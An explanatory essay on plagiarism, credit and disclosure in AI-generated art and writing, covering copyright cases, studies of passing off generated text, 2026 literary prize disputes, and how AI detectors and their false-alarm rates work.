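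Scale and automation have changed how people react to imitation. Japan's manga and anime industries have long accepted fan art that reuses their characters, but in October 2022 people who made AI pictures in the style of well-known manga artists received death threats. Sarkar suggests that people see a handmade copy as a work of its own because of the labour in it, but see a mechanical copy that takes little effort as mere duplication.

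Artists also have a practical reason to object to imitation by models. They could tolerate imitators who each needed years of practice and then worked slowly. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, had thousands of imitators within weeks, because users of Stable Diffusion found that adding his name to a prompt produced better pictures. According to Goetze, he and other artists reported less interest in their commissioned work, and the developer, Stability AI, disabled the use of his name only after he objected in public. Such losses could justify a new rule, such as requiring consent before anyone fine-tunes a model on a living artist's work. But they don't make imitation plagiarism, because increasing the number of openly labelled imitations doesn't deceive more people.

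### Is building the models theft?

Goetze agrees that most charges of theft against AI art fail. Nobody has lost an original, exact copies are rare, and style imitation shows only that some people misuse the tools. The charge that survives concerns the labour that artists put into the pictures developers collected. It draws on the English philosopher John Locke, who held that people come to own things by working on them:

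1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
2. If they mix their labour with materials they are free to use, they own the result.
3. Artists mix creative labour with ideas, techniques and older works that belong to everyone, so they own what they make.
4. Developers took billions of these works from the web, without consent, to build image generators.
5. Using what belongs to someone else without consent is theft, unless an accepted practice makes asking unnecessary.
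6. No accepted practice covered the building of AI models, so building the generators was theft.

Artists who protest against AI have compared training models on their work to baking bread with stolen wheat. The baker does real work but has no right to the wheat.

Human artists also use one another's work without asking, which is why the argument needs the exception for accepted practices. Artists who post pictures online expect other people to look at and learn from them, and are generally glad of it. Until recently, most didn't know that companies were collecting the same pictures to train models. Goetze compares these artists to people who share personal details on Facebook to keep in touch with friends, then find that the company uses those details to target advertisements.

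This comparison is the best part of the argument, and it fits Mengert's complaint exactly. But it rests on what artists expected when hardly anyone had thought about training, so the lack of a custom permitting training doesn't mean that custom forbade it. Artists knew, or could have known, that search engines copied and indexed their pictures, and few called that theft.

The philosopher Robert Nozick questioned Locke's view that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them, asking whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea then owns the sea. Goetze sets such doubts aside. Even if artists do own their works, ownership never gives complete control. A homeowner can keep strangers out of the house but can't stop them from sketching it from the street. Defenders of AI think training resembles sketching, critics think it resembles breaking in, and Locke's account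 of property doesn't settle which is right.

Goetze also argues that image generators take opportunities from artists, who are already badly off, and give the benefits to large technology companies. Locke thought that people may take from what is common only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others, and Goetze thinks the generators break this rule by crowding out artists. This harm may be unjust, but it isn't theft, because a generator trained only on pictures its developer had paid for would compete with illustrators just as much. Goetze accepts that paying royalties would not solve the problem.

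If the argument succeeds, most chatbots depend on theft too, as Goetze accepts, and so might tools that only describe or classify pictures. The argument would apply even if the models credited every artist by name, so its success would not show that they plagiarise.

### Do models learn as apprentices do?

Defenders of AI often reply that models learn just as artists do. Apprentices copied their masters' paintings until they could make their own, and art students still learn from pictures they haven't paid for. On this view, a model does the same with more pictures, and stopping it would be like forbidding artists to study other people's work.

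Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke*, an essay by the artist Eryk Salvaggio, tests the comparison between AI models and human learners against how European apprentices trained. Apprentices paid for access to a master, mixed paint, stretched canvases, drew from nature and got constant feedback on their work. Their copies could be sold, but only under the master's name. Salvaggio also points out that a human apprentice exists before seeing any paintings, whereas a model is created by training on them. A ban on that training would therefore restrict a company that collects pictures to build a product, rather than keep a young artist out of the museum.

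The fees that apprentices paid prove little, since modern students learn from library books and websites for free. The claim that models get no feedback is also too broad, because developers adjust many of them using people's ratings of the output. The point about the company is stronger. Even if training closely resembled human learning, the rules for people and for products could reasonably differ, just as people may remember a film they see at the cinema but may not record it.

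The comparison does work against the cruder claim that every generated picture is a collage of stolen pieces. A model trained on thousands of pictures of trees can draw a tree that isn't in any of them, and nobody would call the new picture plagiarism if a person had drawn it.

### Does the credit belong to the user?

Sarkar instead asks what people do with the material they reuse. All writing and art draws on earlier works, most of which nobody could name, and each community decides which sources should be credited. Collage artists don't credit the photographers whose magazine pictures they cut up, and jazz musicians quote one another's tunes without announcing it. He argues that AI shifts creative work from producing material to "critical integration", in which people judge a model's output and fit it into something larger. He also argues that discussions of credit should recognise the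 user's creative voice.

This explains why reuse without credit isn't enough to condemn generated work, since the same standard would condemn nearly all human work. But it describes less well what happens when people use a model. A collage artist knows which magazine she cut up, and a jazz quotation works because listeners recognise the tune. With a model, neither the user nor the audience knows whose work a phrase draws on. Critical integration also describes only careful users, not those who accept the first result.

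If communities set the rules for credit, artists' communities have a say too, and many have objected strongly to AI imitations. Sarkar's paper gives the manga dispute as an example. Elsewhere he has rejected the phrase "human-AI collaboration" because, he argues, the real collaborators are the people whose work trained the model. A user can deserve credit for choosing and arranging the material and still be indebted to those people.

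### What the courts have decided

American courts are deciding whether developers may copy works to train models. The main issue is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. These cases are about permission rather than credit, so a developer could win all of them and still sell a model that never names an author.

Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. One of them, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use because it transformed them, but that keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

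Two days after the Anthropic ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against Kadrey and other authors. He stressed that they had presented too little evidence and that his decision didn't make training on copyrighted books legal in general. Cooper explains that Chhabria thought market dilution, in which large numbers of generated works lower demand for the originals, could count against fair use if authors proved it. The data on falling earnings from self-published novels could therefore become important in later cases.

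Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised most of a book may itself be a copy of it, which would make every download of the model a possible copyright infringement. Courts had not been receptive to this idea when the paper was written. It would also be hard to pursue in a class action, where one lawsuit covers many authors, because a model may have memorised one author's novel and almost nothing of another's.

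In late 2026 the courts had still not settled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is lawful. In September a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence for a legal search tool trained on summaries from its rival Westlaw, but it distinguished that tool from generative AI. Elsevier, Hachette, Macmillan and the novelist Scott Turow had sued Meta in May, alleging that it trained its Llama models on works from pirate libraries. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

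## Is it dishonest to sign what a model wrote?

Signing generated text could be dishonest even if developers had permission for every book their models learned from. Passing off means presenting work as one's own when someone or something else produced it. A sister does this if she signs a generated birthday poem and lets her brother believe she wrote it. Scholars disagree about whether this is plagiarism, since no author loses credit, and, if it isn't, about what is wrong with it.

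### Can anyone plagiarise a machine?

Some people think plagiarism is wrong because it harms the source. On this view, signing a model's text isn't plagiarism, because the model loses nothing when a user leaves out its name. Accused students have used this argument in their defence. *Accused* (2023), a study of how students respond to allegations of using ChatGPT, quotes one who advised showing the professor the terms of use, because "You can't plagiarize what you own." Others replied that it was academic dishonesty anyway. Some rules also leave out models because they refer only to people. *Legal and ethical considerations regarding the use of ChatGPT in education* (2023), for example, cites a Greek law against concealing the contribution of "other persons" to scientific work.

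*ChatGPT: More than a Weapon of Mass Deception* (2023) makes a more careful version of the argument. It doubts that anyone can plagiarise a machine, because there is no person to steal from, but still calls it fraud for students to submit a machine's output as their own. They misrepresent the work and fail to develop or demonstrate the ability the assignment was meant to teach.

Others think plagiarism was always largely a fraud on the audience, so the lack of a plagiarized author changes little. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner described it as fraud, but *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* notes his qualification that the deception matters only when readers care about it. James O'Sullivan's newsletter essay *Writing is thinking* explains why readers of an argument might care. They trust the author because they take an example or a change of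 direction as evidence that somebody considered the alternatives. Readers give generated prose the same trust, although nobody considered the alternatives.

*Plagiarism* (2008), which predates the current tools, makes a good objection to this view. Anyone who says readers have been deceived must say what false thing they now believe. Copy-editors rewrite sentences without telling readers, and nobody minds. With generated text, the false belief is often easy to name. A teacher who reads a generated essay wrongly believes the student can build an argument, which is the one thing the essay was supposed to show. But someone who reads generated dishwasher instructions has no false belief worth mentioning.

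Most people condemn passing off work as your own even when no person is wronged by it. In *Not All Authors Are Equal*, Brake, Lee and Friedman (2026) asked 1,705 Americans about Emma, who enters a poetry contest with a poem she didn't write. Participants rated her at 5.67 on a seven-point scale of immorality when she got the poem from ChatGPT, and 5.65 when a friend wrote it for her. They rated copying from a little-known blog somewhat worse, at 6.18.

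In a later experiment, the source either let Emma use the poem however she liked or asked her not to share it. A friend's refusal raised the disapproval rating from 4.04 to 5.88, and a blog's raised it from 4.39 to 6.02. A refusal by ChatGPT made no reliable difference (4.53 against 4.91). So wronging the source increases disapproval of plagiarism, but much of the disapproval remains even when the source gives permission.

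Brake and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to the undeserved benefit, as Silver and Shaw had done for harmless plagiarism between people in *No Harm Still Foul*. To rule out deception of the audience, Brake and colleagues changed the contest to a private foundation that paid for every good poem and announced no winners. The rating for using ChatGPT with permission was still 5.33. But Emma still deceived the foundation, and it is hard to see how she could have gained credit falsely without deceiving somebody, so the undeserved benefit and the deception seem to be the same wrong. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the participants in that experiment, mostly for failing attention checks.

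Passing off generated text therefore wrongs the audience, as plagiarism does, but doesn't wrong an author. That would make it a lesser offence, and other studies suggest that people treat it as one. Choung and Kim found that participants judged copying from an AI less unethical than copying from a person, partly because they thought an AI less capable of being harmed. In *Plagiarism and AI-generated content*, Shariff, Longoni and Tully (2023) asked 431 students to imagine that they had forgotten an essay and found one they could reword. About 46% said they would submit it if it came from an AI, compared with 25% if another student had written it.

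### Ghostwriters, studio assistants and editors

People have long signed work that others helped to make, and the public accepts some of these arrangements and not others. In *The Property in Intellectual Property* (Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier, 2026), about 170 Americans judged each of several cases:

| What someone did | Share who found it unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Published a colleague's finished work as their own | 95% |
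| Claimed the work of a forgotten, long-dead creator | 93% |
| Claimed an AI's work as their own | 86% |
| Claimed a hired ghostwriter's work as their own | 85% |
| Used a pen name for a well-received work | 7% |
| Adapted someone else's work and credited them | 4% |

People disapproved of a businessman who used a ghostwriter almost exactly as much as they did when the writer was a machine, even though the ghostwriter had agreed to the arrangement. So consent and pay can't be what makes ghostwriting acceptable, although they do protect the ghostwriter. But the example was unflattering, because the businessman was wealthy, had no writing experience, and hired someone to write a book so that he could be known as an author, then took the praise.

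A president's speech is different because listeners know that presidents have speechwriters. They give the president little or no credit for the phrasing and want to know whether the president stands behind the promises. Few people object to studio assistants, either, when buyers know about them. In 1618 Rubens sent a customer a list of paintings that distinguished those he had painted himself from those his pupils had begun and he had retouched. Damien Hirst has said openly that assistants painted nearly all of his spot paintings.

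Readers expect editors to make only limited changes. Gordon Lish cut Raymond Carver's 1981 story collection by about half, and Carver once begged him to stop publication. When the extent of the cuts became known, critics began to ask whether the style they had admired was Carver's or Lish's.

In all these cases, payment and consent make the arrangement fair to the helper, but it is honest toward the audience only if they know about it. A model needs neither payment nor consent, so whether it is honest to sign its work depends almost entirely on what the audience assumes. Those assumptions are still changing. Someone who receives a fluent business email in 2026 may well assume that a model helped, in which case the signature doesn't deceive them, but few people yet assume this about a poem.

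### The AI Ghostwriter Effect

People often sign generated text that they don't think of as theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) named this habit in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, after two experiments in 2022 with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In July, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of a generated one, chose one from three generated options, and accepted one generated postcard without changes. They posted all four on a website and filled in an "author" box.

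Most participants said that the generated postcards should belong to the AI more than to them. Yet for each kind of generated postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI as an author. Seventeen thought that people shouldn't have to disclose AI help at all. One called the AI "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", another thought it was enough to review the text before sending it, and another feared that people would be offended to learn that the sender "couldn't be bothered".

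The result depended heavily on the form that people filled in. In December, 96 other people received two generated postcards and were told that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other. This time they picked the author from a menu that included the AI and Sasha. About 74% credited the AI, compared with 23% in the matching part of the July experiment. The two groups differed in other ways, but many people in July may have left out the AI because they didn't think to name it, not because they wanted to hide it.

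The December participants credited Sasha slightly more often, 79 times against 71. Draxler and colleagues report this as a very strong statistical difference, but a net change of eight people is too small to produce one, so it is unclear whether people treat a human ghostwriter better. The postcards also described trips that had never happened, and nobody was going to receive them. A later paper, *Authorship Drift* (2026), notes that other studies have found gaps between how much of a text people claim and how much they contributed, but that few have measured both systematically.

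### Little credit for success, full blame for failure

People have a practical reason to keep quiet about a model's help. Klenk describes an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who use generative AI are open to blame if the result is bad, but don't deserve matching praise if it is good.

Suppose a journalist has a model write an obituary. If it is beautifully written, readers who learn how she produced it will admire her less, because the skill wasn't hers. If it names the wrong widow, she can't blame the model, because she could have checked the name and she chose to publish. Praise for writing usually depends on the writer's skill and effort, but she is to blame for a mistake if she had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. If she told readers about the model, she would therefore lose the praise and still be responsible for the mistake.

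Taking responsibility for text you didn't write isn't entirely new, since newspaper editors already take the blame for their reporters' errors. But the reporter gets the praise for a fine obituary, whereas no particular person has earned the praise that a model's user doesn't deserve. How much the user deserves depends on what she contributed. If she interviewed the family and told the model which stories to use and why, much of the achievement is hers.

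Hurshman et al. (2025) go further in *Authorship without writing*, arguing that a researcher who has a model draft a whole paper can, under certain conditions, be its author. They compare this researcher to the senior author in many sciences, who guides the project and vouches for the result without necessarily writing a word. The comparison is good for science, where the discovery usually matters more than the sentences, but much weaker for a poem, where the wording is most of the achievement. A senior author's name also appears beside the names of the people who did the writing, so readers aren't misled about who wrote the paper.

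### Condolences, apologies and fan mail

In private writing, the reader often cares less about the writer's skill than about what the writer feels. *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (Sahebi and Montefiore, 2026) compares a colleague who admires meeting notes that ChatGPT tidied up with a daughter who hears her mother's best friend give a eulogy that a model wrote. The colleague is slightly wrong about somebody's note-taking, while the daughter may be wrong about what her mother's friend felt. In the version republished in Rationale Magazine (2026), the two philosophers conclude that how much this matters depends on social norms, which can change, and that being open lets other people form more accurate beliefs.

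But disclosing the use of AI doesn't always help. In February 2023, after a mass shooting at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students a message about caring for one another, with a note at the bottom saying that the text paraphrased ChatGPT. Students were angry, and administrators apologised. The office had been honest about where the words came from, but students objected because a message of sympathy is valuable mainly as a sign that somebody stopped to think about them, and they took the note to mean that nobody had done so for long.

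Experiments suggest that people care more about the effort behind a message than about whether a machine helped write it. In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei had 208 adults describe a personal situation, such as burnout, to an imagined close friend. Everyone received a thoughtful reply. Those told that the friend had used AI to improve it thought the friend had made less effort, and felt less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of it. People reacted just as badly when the friend had got help from another person. Other researchers have found that people consider apologies less effective if AI wrote them. An imagined friend is a weak substitute for a real one, but people describe real cases in similar terms. In *Why Are People Using AI to Text Their Friends?*, published by the newsletter morningfyi,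 a woman said that an AI-written text from a friend or partner "feels like a betrayal", and that she would rather get the "wrong" message and talk about it.

Google faced this reaction during the 2024 Paris Olympics. In its advertisement "Dear Sydney", a father asks the company's Gemini model to help his young daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone, because it has to be "just right". Critics answered that a child's letter to her hero doesn't need to be just right and its mistakes are part of its charm. Many also thought the girl would lose the chance to work out what she admired and how to say it. Google defended the letter as a starting point, but pulled the advertisement from Olympic coverage after about a week. The critics were mostly right, because an athlete can get polished praise anywhere and the girl had nothing to gain from polish. However, the father's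 prompt included her plan to break McLaughlin-Levrone's world record, so the letter would still have contained something of hers.

The best defense of generated messages is that people can sincerely mean words they didn't write, as senders of greeting cards do. Someone who reads five generated drafts of a condolence note and sends the truest may be just as sincere, but the message can still mislead in a way a card doesn't. Draxler and colleagues point out that a handwritten note on a printed card traditionally showed which words were the sender's, and a generated message has no such sign.

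In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), Christian loves Roxane and signs the love letters that the more eloquent Cyrano writes for him. Christian means what the letters say, but Roxane falls in love with the mind behind them, believing it is his. A grieving friend who borrows two sentences of sympathy doesn't run this risk, because the recipient won't judge her mind by them. The risk of misleading the recipient grows with the length and originality of the message, and with how much the recipient learns about the sender from it.

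### What schools, journals and publishers require

In schools, disclosure solves only part of the problem. An essay tests what a student can do, so a note saying that a model wrote it makes the essay honest but useless as a test. Teachers therefore have to decide which tasks students must do alone. *ChatGPT, The CUPID Model, and Low-Stakes Writing* lists five tactics: catch AI use, make use of it, prevent it, ignore it, or remove the incentive for it. Prevention has an advantage over catching because, as Strasser (2023) points out in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, nobody can establish beyond doubt from a text alone that a person wrote it. This may push universities back towards exams in person.

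Journals are mostly concerned with who will answer for a paper. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the Romantic idea of an author, which stresses individual labour and originality, with the idea used in journalism and science, where authors must also take responsibility for what they publish. Earp's *Doing ethics with AI* (2025) reports that most major medical and bioethics publishers say a model can't be an author because it can't take responsibility, but they often let authors use one to polish their text if they disclose it. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that policies otherwise ranged from bans to encouragement.

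The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Redefining plagiarism in the age of AI* is stricter. It applies the same rule to human and machine ghostwriters of scientific papers, who must either become authors or be declared by name. According to the page, there is "no clean way" to have a machine write a paper, because a machine can't be an author. That seems too quick, since a researcher can declare a model by name as easily as a human ghostwriter.

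Many researchers ignore the rules anyway and don't disclose their use of models (*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, 2026). In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), the philosopher Udo Schuklenk, who has edited *Bioethics* for 25 years, argues that editors can't verify who wrote a manuscript, so they should stop trying and instead require a guarantor, a named person who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts the consequences if they are false. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it leaves hiring committees and funders to decide who deserves credit. They are no better than editors at finding out who wrote what, although the number of papers can be a clue, since some authors now send *Bioethics* two or three full-length manuscripts a week.

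Trade publishing has less need for someone to answer for a text's accuracy, since a false detail in a novel rarely hurts anyone, but more reason to tell readers about AI use, since they often choose a book for the author's voice. Yet when Amazon introduced a disclosure rule for self-published books in September 2023, it asked authors to tell the company about AI-generated text and did not pass this information on to customers. Authors who had used AI only for assistance did not have to report it. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, took the opposite approach and launched a "Human Authored" mark, which relies on the author's word that a person wrote the text, apart from minor uses of AI such as spelling and grammar checks.

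## What happens when a work is suspected of being generated?

Disclosure rules and "Human Authored" marks depend on authors telling the truth. In 2026 several publishers and prize organisers had to decide what to do when others doubted an author's word. In March Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*. Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages publishing has more questions than answers* (2026) reports that readers had complained about the prose for months, but Hachette acted only after the New York Times approached it with evidence of AI use. Ballard denied using AI herself and said an acquaintance who edited an earlier version had used it.

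### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May the literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a competition for unpublished fiction. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Within a week Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI, posted that the story looked 100% AI-generated. Other readers pointed to its many dashes and its repeated "not this, but that" descriptions, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

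The AI detector Pangram flagged Nazir's story and two others. Scroll.in reports scores of 100% for John Edward DeMicoli of Malta and 88% for Sharon Aruparayil of India. Jenna Russell, a researcher at Pangram, said that none of the winning stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written.

All three authors rejected the accusations. Nazir argued that detectors often mistake polished human prose for AI writing. He also said that he dictates his stories using speech-to-text software because chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long. Some dictation programs use a language model to tidy up speech, which might affect a detector's score, but it is unclear whether his did.

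Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), disclosed that the magazine had shown the story to the chatbot Claude, which answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This was weak evidence, because the error rate of such chatbot judgments is unknown. Rausing wrote that "perhaps we never will know" and that the accusations might themselves reflect AI bias.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to use AI detectors. Its director-general, Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that giving them unpublished fiction would raise concerns about consent and ownership. Instead, the Foundation spent a month questioning the winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. In June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was satisfied nobody had used AI to write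 the winning stories. Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries.

Drafts and interviews are better evidence than a chatbot's opinion, but Farook's statement does not describe the drafts, so outsiders have to trust the Foundation's judgment. Much of the criticism was also about quality. The novelist Marlon James mocked the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". An odd simile is weak evidence of who wrote it, since people wrote many of them before 2022.

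### Jerry Falade's crime novel

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, sold his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, to an imprint of Macmillan after 14 publishers bid for it, in a deal reportedly worth more than $2 million. In late July his agents withdrew the book. In an email quoted in Vanguard's *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations* (2026), they said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved" or substantiate his assurance that he had written it without AI.

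Falade's American agent, Marc Gerald, said that Falade had given conflicting answers about AI after an editor raised concerns, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). Falade says he used AI only for research. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that he also denies being asked about AI use, which contradicts the agents' email. He says he has time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book.

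The agents never said that AI had written the novel and have published no evidence. Plagiarism Today points out that they gave up a commission of at least $300,000, which suggests that their doubts were serious but does not establish who wrote the book. Publishers also have a commercial reason to avoid a manuscript of doubtful authorship, because US copyright does not protect text that a machine wrote. Falade could therefore have lost the deal even if he wrote every word himself.

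### Thélyson Orélien's novel

*C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien, follows a Haitian man's dangerous journey to Canada. It topped the French bestseller list and sold about 35,000 copies, according to Cordingley's *Ghostwriting or Genius?* (2026). On September 2 it was one of 16 novels on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. On September 21 it won a prize from the bookselling chain Fnac.

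Then an anonymous account on X claimed that AI had written nearly all of it, and a Pangram analysis supported the claim. Orélien denied using AI. His publishers, Grasset in France and Boréal in Canada, stood by him at first, and 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reported that different detectors gave contradictory results. On September 25 the Goncourt Academy removed the novel, saying it was "in all likelihood" very largely AI-generated, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). The Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, later defended the decision in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), saying that everything pointed the same way whichever detector was used. This seems to conflict with the earlier reports of contradictory results, unless the Academy used different tools or later tests.

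In October Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien after an outside analysis found traces of AI tools in the metadata of some files (the information that programs store alongside a text). Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026) reports that Boréal could not establish how he had used AI and said there might never be a definitive answer. Such traces could come from a program that wrote a chapter or from one that corrected its spelling. In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its planned 2027 edition, citing undisclosed use of generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in how people see such cases.

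Orélien also faces accusations of plagiarism. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, describes old, documented plagiarism in several of Orélien's earlier texts and argues that his critics confused it with the claim about the novel. Plagiarism may give a publisher a reason to distrust an author, but it is not evidence that a language model wrote a later book.

### The Caine Prize

In October the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", a story about a father who ruins his family by buying exotic fish. Days later The Atlantic reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost the whole story. The only part it did not flag was an excerpt from another author's poem, according to *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026). Kundizeza denied using AI and said he had drawn on his own family's life during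 Zimbabwe's economic collapse. He also said that differences from his earlier work were not suspicious, since writers change and improve.

The organisers spent a month interviewing the people involved and studying drafts and timestamps. They established that the writer had worked on the story for 27 hours and let the award stand, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The Atlantic defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winners as human.

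Two prizes relied mainly on drafts and cleared their winners, while a third relied heavily on detectors and removed its nominee. Which approach is more reliable depends on how often the detectors are wrong.

### How AI detectors decide

A detector can only estimate whether a text is more like language model output than like human writing, because it has no record of who wrote the text.

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was by running it through a language model and recording the probability the model assigned to each word. The usual measure, perplexity, is 1 divided by the typical probability. A text whose words typically have a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a text whose words typically have a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Models tend to choose likely words, so a detector with a cutoff of 5 would flag the first text and pass the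 second. But some people also write predictably, especially if they have a small vocabulary or follow a standard format. Detectors can also flag famous documents, because the model has memorised them.

Pangram's developers train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on human texts and on generated texts that match them in topic and length. When the classifier mistakes a human text for a generated one, they add similar examples and train it again. It scores a long text section by section, so a result of 88% means that it flagged about 88% of the text, not that the author is 88% likely to have used AI. The result also comes without a reason that a writer could rebut.

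The best detectors are much more accurate than their reputation suggests. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested four detectors on nearly 2,000 human passages, including extracts from novels, and on generated versions of them. Pangram made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages, and only it could catch nearly all the generated text while keeping false alarms below 0.5%. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of the human passages. People who often use ChatGPT for writing can also be good at detecting generated text. Russell and two colleagues found in 2025 that the majority vote of five such people was right about 299 of 300 articles.

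Neither test resembles the hardest cases. Pangram missed almost all the passages by models fine-tuned on one author's books, so it may catch careless cheats but miss determined ones. Even a correct flag can't show how much of a work the person contributed. A detector might well flag the sister's polished birthday poem, although the affection and the details about the boat and her brother came from her.

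### Why a low false-alarm rate still accuses innocent writers

A false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, all written by people, and runs them through a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector will wrongly flag about 100 of them, even though it is right about the other 99%.

If some manuscripts are generated, the flags become more informative. The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of generated manuscripts.

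| Generated manuscripts out of 10,000 | Generated ones flagged | Human ones flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |

The same flag can therefore be wrong about half the time at a publisher that receives few generated manuscripts, but strong evidence at one that receives many. Pangram's makers report a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, which would mean one wrong accusation in the example instead of 100. But people check far more than 10,000 texts, so even at that rate some writers would be wrongly accused. They would still need a way to clear their names.

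At that rate, three false alarms among five Commonwealth winners would be practically impossible, so the rate for this kind of fiction matters more than the average. Pangram flagged none of the 25 earlier Caine winners and none of about 65 Commonwealth winners from 2012 to 2024, which is a rough check on that rate. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The check may also make the detector look more accurate than it is, since those stories had been online for years and its training data may have included them as examples of human writing.

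Even with a false alarm rate of 3%, three false alarms among five stories would happen about once in 4,000 prizes if the errors were independent. So either the Foundation's review missed some use of AI, or recent prizewinning fiction sets off detectors far more often than older fiction did. The second is possible if the same judges favoured several stories in a style that models also imitate, because the errors would then tend to occur together. Testing detectors on new fiction written under observation would help settle which explanation is right.

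### Does suspicion fall unevenly?

Several of the accused authors or their supporters blame racism. Orélien has denounced what Chauvin (2026), in *Rentrée littéraire 2026*, calls a racist cabal, and Falade thinks his race contributed to the scrutiny of his book. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that "it is racism". Racial bias could affect accusations in at least two ways, since detectors could make more mistakes about some writers, or people could check some writers more often.

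In the best-known study of AI detectors, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them in 2023 on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but hardly any by American eighth-graders. The non-native speakers' essays used simpler and more predictable language, which a perplexity test counts as evidence of AI writing. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, cites this bias as an argument against the checks on Commonwealth winners.

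But the study predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false alarms for non-native English writing. The clean results for earlier Caine and Commonwealth winners, most of them from Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific, also count against a large bias in Pangram. The charge of bias is therefore strong against the older detectors, which some schools may still use, but weak against Pangram, which was used in most of the 2026 cases.

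Selective checking is harder to rule out. Suppose a detector has the same 1% error rate for everybody, and people check 10,000 books by one group of authors but only 1,000 by another. They will wrongly flag about 100 books by the first group and 10 by the second. Finding out whether this happened in 2026 would require a record of which books people checked, including those that passed. NPR reports that all the authors in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite. But Pangram also flagged the story by DeMicoli, who won the prize for Canada and Europe, and The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* describes a similar dispute over Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's novel *Wild Horse Country*. These cases show that suspicion extends to other authors, but they are too few to show whether it is fair.

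The critic Lina Abushouk suggests another explanation in an essay quoted by Global Voices. Publishers and prize juries have long rewarded a particular kind of "authentic" postcolonial prose, with dense atmosphere, heavy landscapes and enduring poverty, and language models learned the formula from published books. A Caribbean writer who has learned what juries like may therefore sound like a model without having used one. If she is right, the problem began with literary taste, and a better detector could at most reduce the harm.

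### Drafts as proof

Drafts are currently the best defence. A language model can produce a finished story in seconds, so a file that grew over weeks, with false starts and abandoned scenes, is evidence that somebody worked on it. Plagiarism Today advises authors to write in software that records a document's history, keep all their notes, and disclose any use of AI. Mertens has also offered drafts, handwritten notes and research as proof.

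This evidence can clear someone who used AI or cast suspicion on someone who didn't. Someone could slowly retype a generated story, or ask a model for a rough draft and several revisions. Doing so for 27 hours would be tedious, but a prize or a large advance might make it worthwhile. An honest writer may have overwritten her old files or thrown away her notebooks. Someone who dictates, as Nazir does, may leave a history in which whole paragraphs appear at once, as if he had pasted them in. Drafts also contain private material and bad sentences that a writer never meant anyone to see.

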